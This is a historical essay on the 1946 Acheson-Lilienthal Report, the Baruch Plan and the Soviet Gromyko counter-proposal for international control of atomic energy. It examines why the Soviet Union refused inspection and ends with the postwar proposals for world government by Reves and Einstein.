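Byrnes appointed Acheson's committee in January 1946, partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. Its members included Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee gave the detailed work to Lilienthal's board of consultants, whose other members were Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The five men toured the atomic plants and worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. None was an expert on the Soviet Union. Wu finds that the board and Acheson's committee said very little about whether Moscow would accept their plan.

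The consultants first considered the obvious idea of banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to make sure nobody built any. They eventually rejected it unanimously. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, gave several reasons.

The main problem with relying on inspection was that making electricity and making bombs involve mostly the same steps. Both require mining and refining uranium, then either separating its isotopes or putting it in a reactor. If a treaty allowed all this for peaceful purposes, a country could legally go most of the way to a bomb, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended. They would need to watch every step on every route from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, one type of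 plant for separating uranium isotopes. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

They also doubted that an inspection agency could hire the right people. Good physicists would not want to spend their careers auditing other people's factories. An agency that did no research would soon fall behind, and its inspectors would not know to look for a factory that used a process new to them. And if every country had its own atomic industry, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

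The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to bar countries from activities that could lead to a bomb, whatever their stated purpose. If only an international body could lawfully mine uranium, for example, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light". Other governments would be warned at the very start of a bomb programme, without having to prove anyone's motives.

### The Atomic Development Authority

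The international body, called the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the plants that separated uranium-235 and the reactors that made plutonium. (Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but a reactor started with enough uranium can turn it into an explosive material.) The Authority would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would recognise a new kind of weapon before anyone could build one in secret. It would license countries and companies to carry out safer activities, such as running small research reactors and producing radioactive materials for medicine.

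The consultants' plan still included inspection. The Authority would have to survey the world for ores, check licensed reactors and investigate suspected secret plants. But the consultants expected a complete secret programme, from mine to bomb, to be too large to hide. Conant and Groves thought the consultants played down inspection too much. McCloy wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society, but Acheson told him that atomic energy could not solve the general problem of relations with Moscow.

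A country could also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stocks of material among many countries. If the Authority had ten equal plants in ten countries, a government that sent soldiers into the one on its soil would gain a tenth of the world's capacity and no finished bombs, since the Authority would not keep any. The consultants thought that government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. In that time the other nine countries could start making their own bombs. They could also go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the seized plant first, as one consultant imagined in a story about a ruler of Ruritania.

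This would work well for a country that trusted most of the other nine, but one with few allies would see nine tenths of the capacity in the hands of possible enemies. The balance would also take years to create, because all the working plants would at first be in the United States.

The plan depended on uranium being scarce. In 1946 people knew of only a few rich deposits, such as Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. The consultants expected new discoveries, but thought that concentrated ores would turn up only in a limited range of geological conditions. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, says that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much more uranium that controlling all the mines was no longer workable.

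### Denatured fuel

The consultants wanted countries to be able to run their own power stations, partly because they thought no one would accept a total international monopoly. Power reactors need fissile material, so the consultants proposed that the Authority supply it in "denatured" form, mixed with something that would spoil it for bombs but leave it usable as fuel. Separating the two would be difficult and easy to detect.

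This is partly sound for uranium. Diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 makes it useless for a bomb, and a country needs a separation plant to reverse the dilution. The danger remains, though, because a reactor that runs on the mixture turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium.

Plutonium is harder to denature. The obvious additive is another isotope, plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early. That makes a bomb harder to design and its power less predictable, but does not prevent one. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. Wu observed, a quarter of a century after the report, that nobody had yet demonstrated it.

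The government published the report on 28 March 1946. By 9 April, according to the Department of State press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves had called together leading scientists from the bomb project to judge how much safety denaturing gave. They concluded that denaturing could add to other controls but could not replace them. The consultants themselves had warned that later discoveries might defeat it.

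Without denaturing, far more activities would have counted as dangerous. The Authority would have had to run most of the world's nuclear power stations itself or inspect them closely, and the report's plan was designed to avoid the need for close inspection.

### Baruch's appointment and what he changed

On 18 March 1946, the day after Acheson sent the report to Byrnes, Truman named Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the UNAEC. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune in finance and had advised presidents of both parties. He knew little about atomic energy, but Truman needed him to win support in Congress. Many members of Congress wanted to keep what they called the secret of the bomb, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had just made them more suspicious. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm Baruch without a hearing after Baruch promised in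 writing that the United States would not sign a treaty or release information without safeguards.

Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy", and he resented that the report was published before he had settled his own position. He took the job seriously only after Truman and Byrnes had agreed to consider his views, and Truman and Baruch later gave different accounts of how much power Truman had given him. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to work under Baruch because they wanted to be free to criticise. John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's team, thought scientists carried the inflexibility of their subject into politics. As a result, the men who had designed the plan had little part in negotiating it.

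At first Baruch wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, not just atomic ones. Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake. Baruch then tried to make atomic control as strict as possible. He complained that the consultants' plan was only a warning system and that the public ought to know how limited that was. Lilienthal agreed that it was a warning system, but he and Acheson replied that nobody could have absolute security. Wu suggests that Baruch's insistence on punishing violators partly made up for the larger disarmament plan that Byrnes had refused him.

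Baruch presented his proposal on 14 June in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). It kept the Authority and most of the consultants' reasoning but differed from the report in several ways.

Baruch's most important addition was punishment, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure". The offences he listed were having a bomb, having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. He left the nations to decide how severe the penalties should be, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the penalties could have included atomic attack. He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The consultants had left out sanctions, on Conant's advice that these were a matter for the Security Council.

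Baruch also reduced the Authority's role in mining. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on his team, doubted that one body could manage all the world's uranium, and mining executives lobbied against international ownership. Baruch therefore gave the Authority "dominion" over ores, a word vague enough to let countries and companies keep their mines under the Authority's supervision. The retreat was limited, because the Authority would still manage every plant that made fissile material in dangerous quantities, and a later American memorandum gave it ownership of all the uranium and thorium mined.

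Wu shows that the consultants had made an early survey of raw materials their first step before Baruch took over, because the Authority could not control ores until it knew where they were. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless count the survey as another of Baruch's changes, since it would have made the Soviet Union reveal its uranium before the United States gave up much in return. Baruch's version was more threatening mainly because it came with punishments that Moscow could not block.

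### Who would give up what, and when

Any plan had to put the concessions in some order, and whichever side went first would be exposed if the other backed out. Bush argued to Acheson's committee that if the United States gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. The U.S. Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces.

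The consultants did not want to discuss stages because they thought other countries would see a schedule written in Washington as a sign of American distrust. They gave in because they expected someone else to write the section if they refused. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, so that Americans could see what position they would be in if someone double-crossed them.

The table compares the four main proposals, including the one that Gromyko presented five days after Baruch spoke.

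| Plan | What the Soviet Union gives up | What the United States gives up | When the American bombs go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | First, access to its basic research; then, gradually, information about its ores and plants, with UN inspection | The same, in step; its most secret practical know-how comes later | At the end, by conversion to peaceful use |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | First, information about its ores and control of them; also the right to run dangerous plants | First, theoretical information; then most other science, then plants and industrial know-how, and bomb design last | At a later stage that the report does not fix; production may continue meanwhile |
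| Baruch, June 1946 | Much the same, plus free access for the Authority's staff and the veto over punishment | Enough information to explain the plan; more after ratification; control of plants stage by stage | When the whole system of control is working |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | The right to make bombs; controls to be worked out afterwards | The right to make bombs | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

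For a long time under either the Acheson-Lilienthal or the Baruch sequence, the United States could have withdrawn without losing much. If it had withdrawn after the treaty came into force and the ores were surveyed, it would still have had its bombs, its factories and the experience of running them, and would have given up only some information. Acheson's committee estimated that the information disclosed for the negotiations might take up to a year off the five that a well-equipped country would need to build a bomb. The United States would also have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was. That would have filled part of a gap in American intelligence, which in 1949 still knew too little about the Soviet atomic programme to put it on the target list.

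The United States could have left the plan with little loss until the Authority took over the American plants or built working ones abroad, where other governments could seize them. The consultants acknowledged this advantage and presented it as a safeguard for the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a "hidden U.S. veto".

In a letter to Truman in July 1946, Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared the American offer to a card game. The Soviet Union had two cards, which were American ignorance of its progress in atomic science and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had much stronger cards, including a stock of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both of its cards immediately, after which the United States would decide whether to go on playing. Wallace wanted a single treaty that fixed the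 timing of every step in advance.

Baruch's defenders could answer that he had already offered something close to this. In his speech he proposed that the Authority's charter fix the stages, or the means of moving from one to the next. The UNAEC's majority later recommended that the commission itself decide when each stage was complete. So the United States would not have had a formal right to stop the process at will.

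But the Americans never said which safeguards would have to be working before they destroyed their bombs, and most members of the commission usually voted with them. They also did not help their case by testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, less than a month after the speech. That month, Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until other countries could no longer arm.

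Baruch had a better answer in October, when he asked why America alone should disarm as a gesture of goodwill. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons in return for a promise from the Soviet Union, which had none, not to build any, with no agreed way to check. The United States would still have kept part of its advantage, because the treaty banned bombs but left factories and fissile material in national hands. It could have rebuilt its small stock faster than any other country could have built a first bomb.

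A compromise between the two plans was conceivable. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs when the survey of Soviet ores began. Acheson's letter accompanying the report left open when production would stop, and the Americans never offered to stop it early.

### The dispute over the veto

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, but Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann, who wanted international control as much as he did, thought the veto hardly mattered. All three made versions of the same argument. A small country that broke the treaty might submit to punishment, but punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would mean a major war. A Soviet veto in New York would not stop the other powers from fighting if they were ready to, and a majority vote would not make them fight if they were not.

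Acheson added that only the United States could conceivably punish the Soviet Union swiftly. He expected Moscow to see Baruch's clause as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance behind an American threat of war. When Baruch consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Dwight Eisenhower for the army and Chester Nimitz for the navy also doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, and only Spaatz supported them.

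The UN Charter already offered a way around the veto. Article 51 lets countries defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack without waiting for a vote. The American delegation pointed this out in July 1946 and suggested that the atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. This would have achieved much of what Baruch wanted without changing the Security Council's rules.

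The American position was also hard to reconcile with American policy elsewhere. In the 1945 negotiations over the UN Charter, the United States insisted on a veto because it would not let others send its troops to war without its consent. In 1948 the Senate asked for limits on the veto in other matters, but its Foreign Relations Committee observed that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of armed force.

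Baruch and his supporters had several replies. He thought that offering a treaty with no certain penalty would deceive the public. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He stressed that the change applied only to atomic energy and that countries would accept it freely, as they accept limits on their sovereignty in any treaty. The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, thought he was right to want an Authority with freedom of action. The Soviet Union had also used its veto often in the first months of the United Nations, so it was reasonable to expect it to use the veto to protect itself.

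A vote without a veto might have had some value even against a great power, because it would have established a violation quickly and publicly, and hesitant governments might then have found it easier to act. But Baruch treated this modest gain as indispensable. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, thought the veto clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Moscow could defend the United Nations voting rules, which many governments valued, instead of explaining why it would not let the Authority own plants on Soviet territory.

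Dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan. In July 1946 Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", and he objected to international inspection as a breach of sovereignty. But in 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote. Wu, following Bechhoefer, regards this as an opening the Americans should have explored, and blames Baruch for refusing to bargain. Baruch had resigned by then, but the American position had not changed.

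### The vote and the end of the talks

After Gromyko rejected the plan, the delegates turned to technical questions, hoping these would be easier. In October 1946 a committee of scientists reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The committee did not consider politics and relied mainly on American publications. Its Soviet member called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was incomplete.

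Baruch then pressed for a decision. On 30 December 1946 the UNAEC approved a report based largely on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gosling dates the vote to 31 December, when the report went to the Security Council, and Zaidi and Dafoe in one passage place the vote in the Council itself. Without Soviet agreement, the vote had no practical effect. Baruch and his team resigned soon afterwards, arguing that the regular American representative at the United Nations should handle the next phase.

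In March 1947 the Security Council sent the matter back to the UNAEC. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, one of which called for destroying all finished and unfinished atomic weapons. The American delegate replied that the real danger was the fissile material inside them, since it could be made into new bombs. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss controlling the material separately from destroying the weapons, and the commission could not agree even on what "destruction" meant. The commission approved a second report in September, with the Soviet Union voting against it.

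By mid-1947 Oppenheimer had lost hope in the negotiations, and he asked Frederick Osborn, who had taken over the American side, to withdraw. Other Americans who had worked on the plan felt the same, but allied governments advised against leaving, and neither side wanted the blame for ending the talks. In January 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the effort failed, but that Americans also had to ask why they had not succeeded in something so important to them. Summerscales reports that he thought the United States should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on a UN commission. He also criticised American politicians for advocating openness while guarding their own secrets.

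His criticism fits how the government had made its policy. It asked technical experts for a plan without asking them whether the Soviet Union would accept it. It then chose a negotiator to satisfy the Senate and let him add terms that most of the experts opposed. Truman approved those terms, although his commitment to international control was already fading. The government never decided what it would trade for Soviet agreement, perhaps partly because many officials believed they had plenty of time. Before the talks opened, Byrnes had told Baruch that the Russians did not seem to know much about atomic energy.

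In May 1948 the UNAEC reported an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and insisted that the talks continue. They went on without result until November 1949, when the Assembly agreed to suspend them, two months after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test.

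## Why the Soviet Union refused inspection

Every version of the American plan required foreigners to enter Soviet mines, factories and laboratories. The Soviet Union never accepted this on terms that most UNAEC members thought would work. In public, its delegates mainly cited national sovereignty, and for decades historians had little other evidence of the reasons for the refusal. In 2020 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published cables that Molotov and Stalin exchanged in the last three months of 1946 about the negotiations.

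### The Gromyko Plan

Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative on 19 June 1946. His three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have committed the countries that signed it never to use atomic weapons, to stop making them, and to destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Breaking it would have been a crime against humanity, which each country would have punished under its own laws.

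In a companion paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), Gromyko asked for two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and another to study how to make sure countries kept the ban. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

These arrangements would have done very little about a great power that cheated. If the Soviet government had built a bomb in secret, Soviet courts would have been responsible for punishing the officials involved, and the Soviet delegate could have vetoed any Security Council action. At the end of July, Gromyko protested that his critics had misread him. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a wire report from New York, he told a closed meeting that the Council should act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. But he did not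 give up the veto, so the Council could have imposed sanctions only on countries that had no veto and were not protected by a country that had one.

Gromyko argued that the ban should come first. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, he asked why any country should stockpile atomic weapons if all agreed to use atomic energy only for the benefit of mankind. He thought an early treaty would improve relations and make the remaining questions easier to settle. He also mentioned poison gas, which a 1925 international agreement had banned in war without any inspection. European armies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, but the agreement had let them keep their stocks, and each side knew the other could retaliate with gas.

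Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet disarmament policy whom Wu quotes, thought Gromyko's proposals were so vague about control that they "constituted no plan at all". Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow made the proposals for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme, without ever expecting Washington to accept them.

### The cables of October to December 1946

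Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought this position was weak. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. He urged a more active approach. David Holloway describes the letter in his introduction to the cables, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Holloway presumes the letter was connected to Stalin's statement to an American journalist, about two weeks later, that strict international control was necessary.

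Molotov was by then in New York for the UN General Assembly. His *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), sent on 27 October, asked Stalin to approve a four-point resolution. The resolution called for all countries to reduce their armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most urgent task, and left the practical work to the Security Council. It did not mention inspection. When Molotov introduced it two days later, he attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. According to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand, he added that nobody could lock a scientific question in a drawer.

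The Americans answered that the Soviet proposal included no controls. Molotov reported this to Stalin in *Cable No. 198* (1946) on 7 November, complaining that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan, and suggested adding a fifth point. It would create permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies to check both the reduction of armaments and the ban on atomic weapons. He warned that if the Assembly adopted this, the Soviet Union would have to follow it with something more specific.

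Stalin agreed on 9 November. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), he asked Molotov to separate control of the atomic ban from control of armaments. Control of the ban "can and should be constant", he wrote, but control of armaments should stop once countries had reduced them, because after that it was "not to our advantage". He also suggested adopting the American proposal on inspection as an addition to the Soviet one and calling the result Russian-American.

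The distinction suited the Soviet Union. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, so inspectors enforcing a ban on them would have had the most to do there. The Soviet Union had kept the larger army, so inspectors counting soldiers and tanks would have learned the most on Soviet territory.

Molotov then drafted plans for a temporary commission for armaments and a permanent one for the atomic ban. In *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946) he proposed leaving out the words that showed the armaments commission was temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise, and Stalin agreed.

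The veto came up at the beginning of December 1946. In *Cable Nos. 512-515* (1946), Molotov argued that a great power needed its veto only while countries were drafting an arms convention, when it could refuse to sign anything it disliked. Once it had signed, it would have to comply. He had found this interpretation in a *New York Herald Tribune* article about American intentions, and he told Stalin that the Soviet Union could accept it. On 4 December he told the General Assembly's political committee that the veto would not apply to the operation of controls. A press report in Papers Past says that the British delegate, Hartley Shawcross, welcomed this as an important concession.

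The concession was smaller than Shawcross thought, because the Security Council would still write the rules for the inspectors and the Soviet Union could veto any rule. On 8 December the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported to its government that Andrei Vyshinsky, standing in for Molotov, seemed to have instructions to concede nothing. He kept repeating that the control commissions would work by the Council's rules. In a further cable, the delegation complained that friendly governments were increasingly willing to accept "ambiguous and plausible compromises".

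Molotov also wanted to delay the date by which countries had to report the troops they kept at home. In *Incoming Cable No. 2209* (1946), Stalin did not object to the purpose but advised against trying, calling the manoeuvre "too transparent" and predicting that the other side would expose it and win an easy victory.

On 14 December the committee unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that contained most of Molotov's wording. Later that month the Soviet Union abstained on the UNAEC report, which described what inspectors would do.

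### How much Stalin wanted an agreement

In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The programme did not slow down for the negotiations. On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed a ban on making atomic weapons, the Soviet government ordered its new design bureau to develop two types. The order, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), set deadlines in January and June 1948 for having them ready to test. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, adding that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

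The crash programme is weaker evidence of Soviet intentions than it may seem. The United States also went on making bombs during the talks, and it would have been rash for the Soviet Union, which had none, to stop work before it had a treaty. Gromyko's remark is a recollection from very late in his life. He also said that Stalin believed the Americans would never disarm, so the remark doesn't show what Stalin would have done if he had believed they would.

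The cables are better evidence, mainly because Molotov and Stalin did not discuss in them how inspection would work. They wrote about wording, the press and who would get the credit. Neither man asked which Soviet sites inspectors would want to see, which ones the Soviet Union would have to keep closed, or what the Americans might offer in return for access. Leaders who expected to live under inspection would presumably have worried about these details. However, Stalin did accept permanent control of an atomic ban in a secret message to a close colleague, whom he had no need to impress.

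Holloway concludes from the cables that the two men took great care over their position, but he doesn't take this to mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he describes two Soviet priorities, building a bomb as fast as possible and keeping the United States from gaining anything diplomatically from its own. A reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped with the second, whether or not anyone in Moscow believed in it.

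The Soviet position moved a little after 1946. In June 1947 the Soviet delegation submitted five pages of suggestions, *Proposals on atomic energy control* (United Nations, 1947). Wu writes that the Soviet terms allowed inspectors to visit declared plants from time to time, but not to be stationed there permanently. The UNAEC's majority complained that Moscow almost ignored the problem of undeclared plants, and American officials thought that the Soviet version of inspection amounted mostly to bookkeeping. The following year, delegates discussed national quotas for atomic production. A November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, stated that quotas were no use without a ban on the weapons.

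### The Soviet reasons for refusal

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for American bombers. Inspectors who surveyed the uranium and visited the plants would have filled many of the gaps in American intelligence that Harmon's committee complained of in 1949. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States, but the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and no way to reach American factories, so it would have gained much less.

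Holloway thinks Stalin did not expect an American attack in the late 1940s, but Stalin did expect another great war in twenty or thirty years. Most of the factories that inspectors would have seen in 1947 would still be standing then, and the United States was building more bombs every year.

Openness also threatened the regime itself. The UNAEC's second report would have let inspectors "visit any accessible place" in a country whose government closely controlled what citizens and foreigners could learn. Inspectors would have seen how badly the war had damaged the country, and perhaps its prison camps. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Stalin opposed any foreign missions on Soviet soil.

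The majority tried to make inspection easier to accept. Its report contained 21 proposals on procedure, some of which would have required inspectors to get a warrant before certain searches. These proposals would have made inspection less of a nuisance, but inspectors would still have seen what the Soviet government wanted to hide. The Americans could not have met this objection by giving up their bombs either, because the Soviet government would have had just as much to hide.

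The Soviet Union also had reason to distrust any international authority run by the United Nations. The American plan won large majorities in both the UNAEC and the General Assembly, and the members of such an authority would probably have voted much the same way. Wu thinks the Soviet Union certainly knew how few votes it could count on, but calls the effect on its decisions a matter for speculation.

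The majority meant to fix the distribution of plants and stockpiles in the treaty, so that the authority could not move them to favour one side. But the authority would still have decided every day whom to license and where to send its inspectors, and Gromyko predicted "arbitrary action". His objection is strong against a body that would own and manage atomic industry inside the Soviet Union, but weaker against inspection alone, since a treaty could have fixed the number of visits and the nationality of the inspectors in advance.

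Under the American plans, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. That was a good reason to reject the American schedule, but it does not explain why Moscow never offered one with alternating steps. The Soviet plan had the opposite fault, since it would have left vulnerable a United States that had discharged most of its army. Wu suspects that the Soviet government also saw some advantage in delay because its own atomic work was progressing.

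Even a perfectly fair system of control would have left the two countries unequal, because American engineers would still have known from experience how to build a bomb. According to an American study from the first months of the monopoly, held in the online collection of the human-rights organisation ICAAD, history offered no example of a powerful country "resigning itself voluntarily to such inferiority". The study predicted that the Soviet Union would build a bomb for that reason alone, and advised Americans not to take offence.

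### The trade-off between transparency and security

The risk that inspectors will find targets applies to arms control in general. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, when negotiation could give them the same outcome as an arms race without the expense. They think the main obstacle is monitoring, because inspection has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping the agreement, but not so much that it endangers the country.

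It is difficult to check an arms agreement without exposing other secrets. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, an announcement of a talk by Vaynman, explains that what inspectors learn can also reveal other capabilities or targets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises the argument that a country may prefer to pay for an arms race when that danger is large enough.

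An invented example shows how two countries that both want a ban can fail to agree on one. One country has atomic bombs. Its rival has none, but it has 100 closed industrial sites that outsiders know nothing about, and any of them could contain a secret bomb plant. Each year inspectors may visit a fixed number of sites, chosen at random. If they visit 40, they have a 40 percent chance of finding the plant, if there is one. The armed country will not give up its bombs unless that chance is at least 80 percent, so it asks for 80 visits.

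Each visit also tells the armed country where a site is and what it makes. The rival thinks that it could survive a war in which it lost 40 sites, but no more than that. It therefore allows 40 visits at most. No number is both 80 or more and 40 or less, so the two countries go on arming. In general:

*an agreement is possible only if visits needed to catch a cheat ≤ visits the inspected country can safely allow*

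The countries can reach agreement if cheating is harder to hide. Suppose a bomb programme needs four separate sites, and finding any one of them exposes it. Then 33 random visits are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the programme, and the countries can agree on any number of visits from 33 to 40. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants relied on similar reasoning when they judged that a complete secret programme would be too large to hide.

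The rival could also safely allow all 100 visits if the armed country had no bombs left. But the armed country will not destroy its bombs until inspection convinces it that the rival has no secret plant. The 1946 quarrel over stages was partly about whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

The technology itself affects how wide the gap is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control. In atomic energy, the two uses overlapped so much that an inspector could not judge a plant without going inside and looking closely.

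Applying the trade-off to 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. The two sides' positions fit this well. The majority wanted access to almost any place, while Moscow offered occasional visits to plants it had declared, and those visits would never have brought an inspector near a secret plant.

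The trade-off can explain the failure only if both governments would have accepted a ban they could safely verify. If Stalin wanted a bomb whether or not anyone else had one, no inspection scheme would have changed his mind.

### Whether any offer could have worked

Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. When Holloway began writing *Stalin and the Bomb*, he shared Niels Bohr's hope that the two countries might have come to see the weapon as a common threat, but he had abandoned it by the time he finished. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* is at least as pessimistic. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on it for the judgement that Stalin was fully committed to the bomb after August 1945 and saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract American knowledge.

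Other historians have focused more on American policy. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that each government wanted the other to take risks that the other would not accept. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* describes American officials who valued the bomb as a source of diplomatic power and expected their monopoly to last many years, which gave them little reason to make a generous offer. Larry Gerber argued in a 1982 article on the Baruch Plan that the problem was already present in the Acheson-Lilienthal version, which also assumed a world order along American lines that Stalin had no wish to join.

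These accounts are largely compatible. Herken and Bernstein help explain why the United States never made a better offer, and Holloway, Craig and Radchenko explain why Stalin would probably have refused one. They disagree about whether Stalin's refusal depended on what the Americans did. Gromyko's remark about Truman suggests that it did to some extent, but Stalin would still have objected to foreigners on Soviet soil under any American policy that included inspection.

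Joseph Lieberman suggested in *The Scorpion and the Tarantula* that Moscow might have let inspectors in if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu points out that nobody can prove or disprove this. Such a concession would have eased the Soviet fear of invasion, but Moscow would still have feared what inspectors would see.

In his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway says that Truman would have done better to tell Stalin about the bomb when they met at Potsdam in July 1945. He thinks this might have reduced the mistrust that followed, though Stalin would still have wanted a bomb. Vladislav Zubok, another historian of Soviet policy, speculates that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe, who cite Zubok, think that an agreement would have required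 a change on that scale, and that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have been enough.

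## Proposals for world government

Some Americans thought the Baruch Plan was too modest to work. It would have taken dangerous atomic plants out of national control, but left every country with an army and the right to go to war. These critics wanted a world government that controlled all serious military force. They argued that states with no authority above them would eventually fight, and that with atomic bombs they would destroy each other.

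### Reves and the cause of war

The most popular version of this argument appeared about two months before Hiroshima, in Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945). Reves, a Hungarian-born literary agent who had sold Winston Churchill's articles to newspapers around the world, thought that all war came from contact between groups that each made their own law and had no law above them. In his account, barons fought each other until a king ruled them, and cities fought each other until they belonged to one state. Each time, the fighting moved up a level, and by 1945 it had reached nation-states, which had no law above them.

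Reves concluded that treaties could not keep the peace, since a sovereign state obeys a treaty only as long as it wants to. He considered the new United Nations Charter to be such a treaty. A law is different because courts and police can enforce it against individuals. He did not draft a constitution, so his book leaves open how a world government would divide votes or command its troops.

Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* sold modestly at first. The Spectator's sceptical review, *The Scapegoat* (1947), reported the publisher's remark that the book's great success came only after 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing. By April 1947 it had sold hundreds of thousands of copies in the United States and had appeared in seventeen other countries, according to Federation's *Mr Emery Reves on international federalism* (1947). In October 1945 the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts,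 Senator J. William Fulbright, Albert Einstein, the novelist Thomas Mann and others signed an open letter that drew on Reves's argument. They thought the UN Charter might last a generation, or with luck a century, and asked whether "Peace by Luck" was enough. They called for a "Federal Constitution of the World", as quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

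Civil wars are a problem for Reves's theory. Americans shared a government in 1861, and the civil war that began that year killed more Americans than any foreign war has. China was returning to civil war while his book was selling. A shared government may make war between its members less likely but does not rule it out, and a civil war in a world state could be fought with atomic weapons.

### Einstein's two versions

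Einstein became the best-known advocate of world government. He first set out a plan in the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, in an article that the broadcaster Raymond Swing wrote from their conversations. As Time's *International* quotes the article, he wanted the United States to announce at once that it would give the secret of the bomb to a world government, rather than to the Soviet Union or the United Nations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would found this government and hand over their entire military strength to it. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution because it was the only one of the three without the bomb.

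This last idea was a clever response to a real problem, since a country that joins a plan written by a stronger rival has to worry about what the rival put in it. Moscow later had this worry about the Baruch Plan. Einstein also opposed moving by small steps, because the United States would keep the bomb in the meantime and other countries would go on distrusting it. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more.

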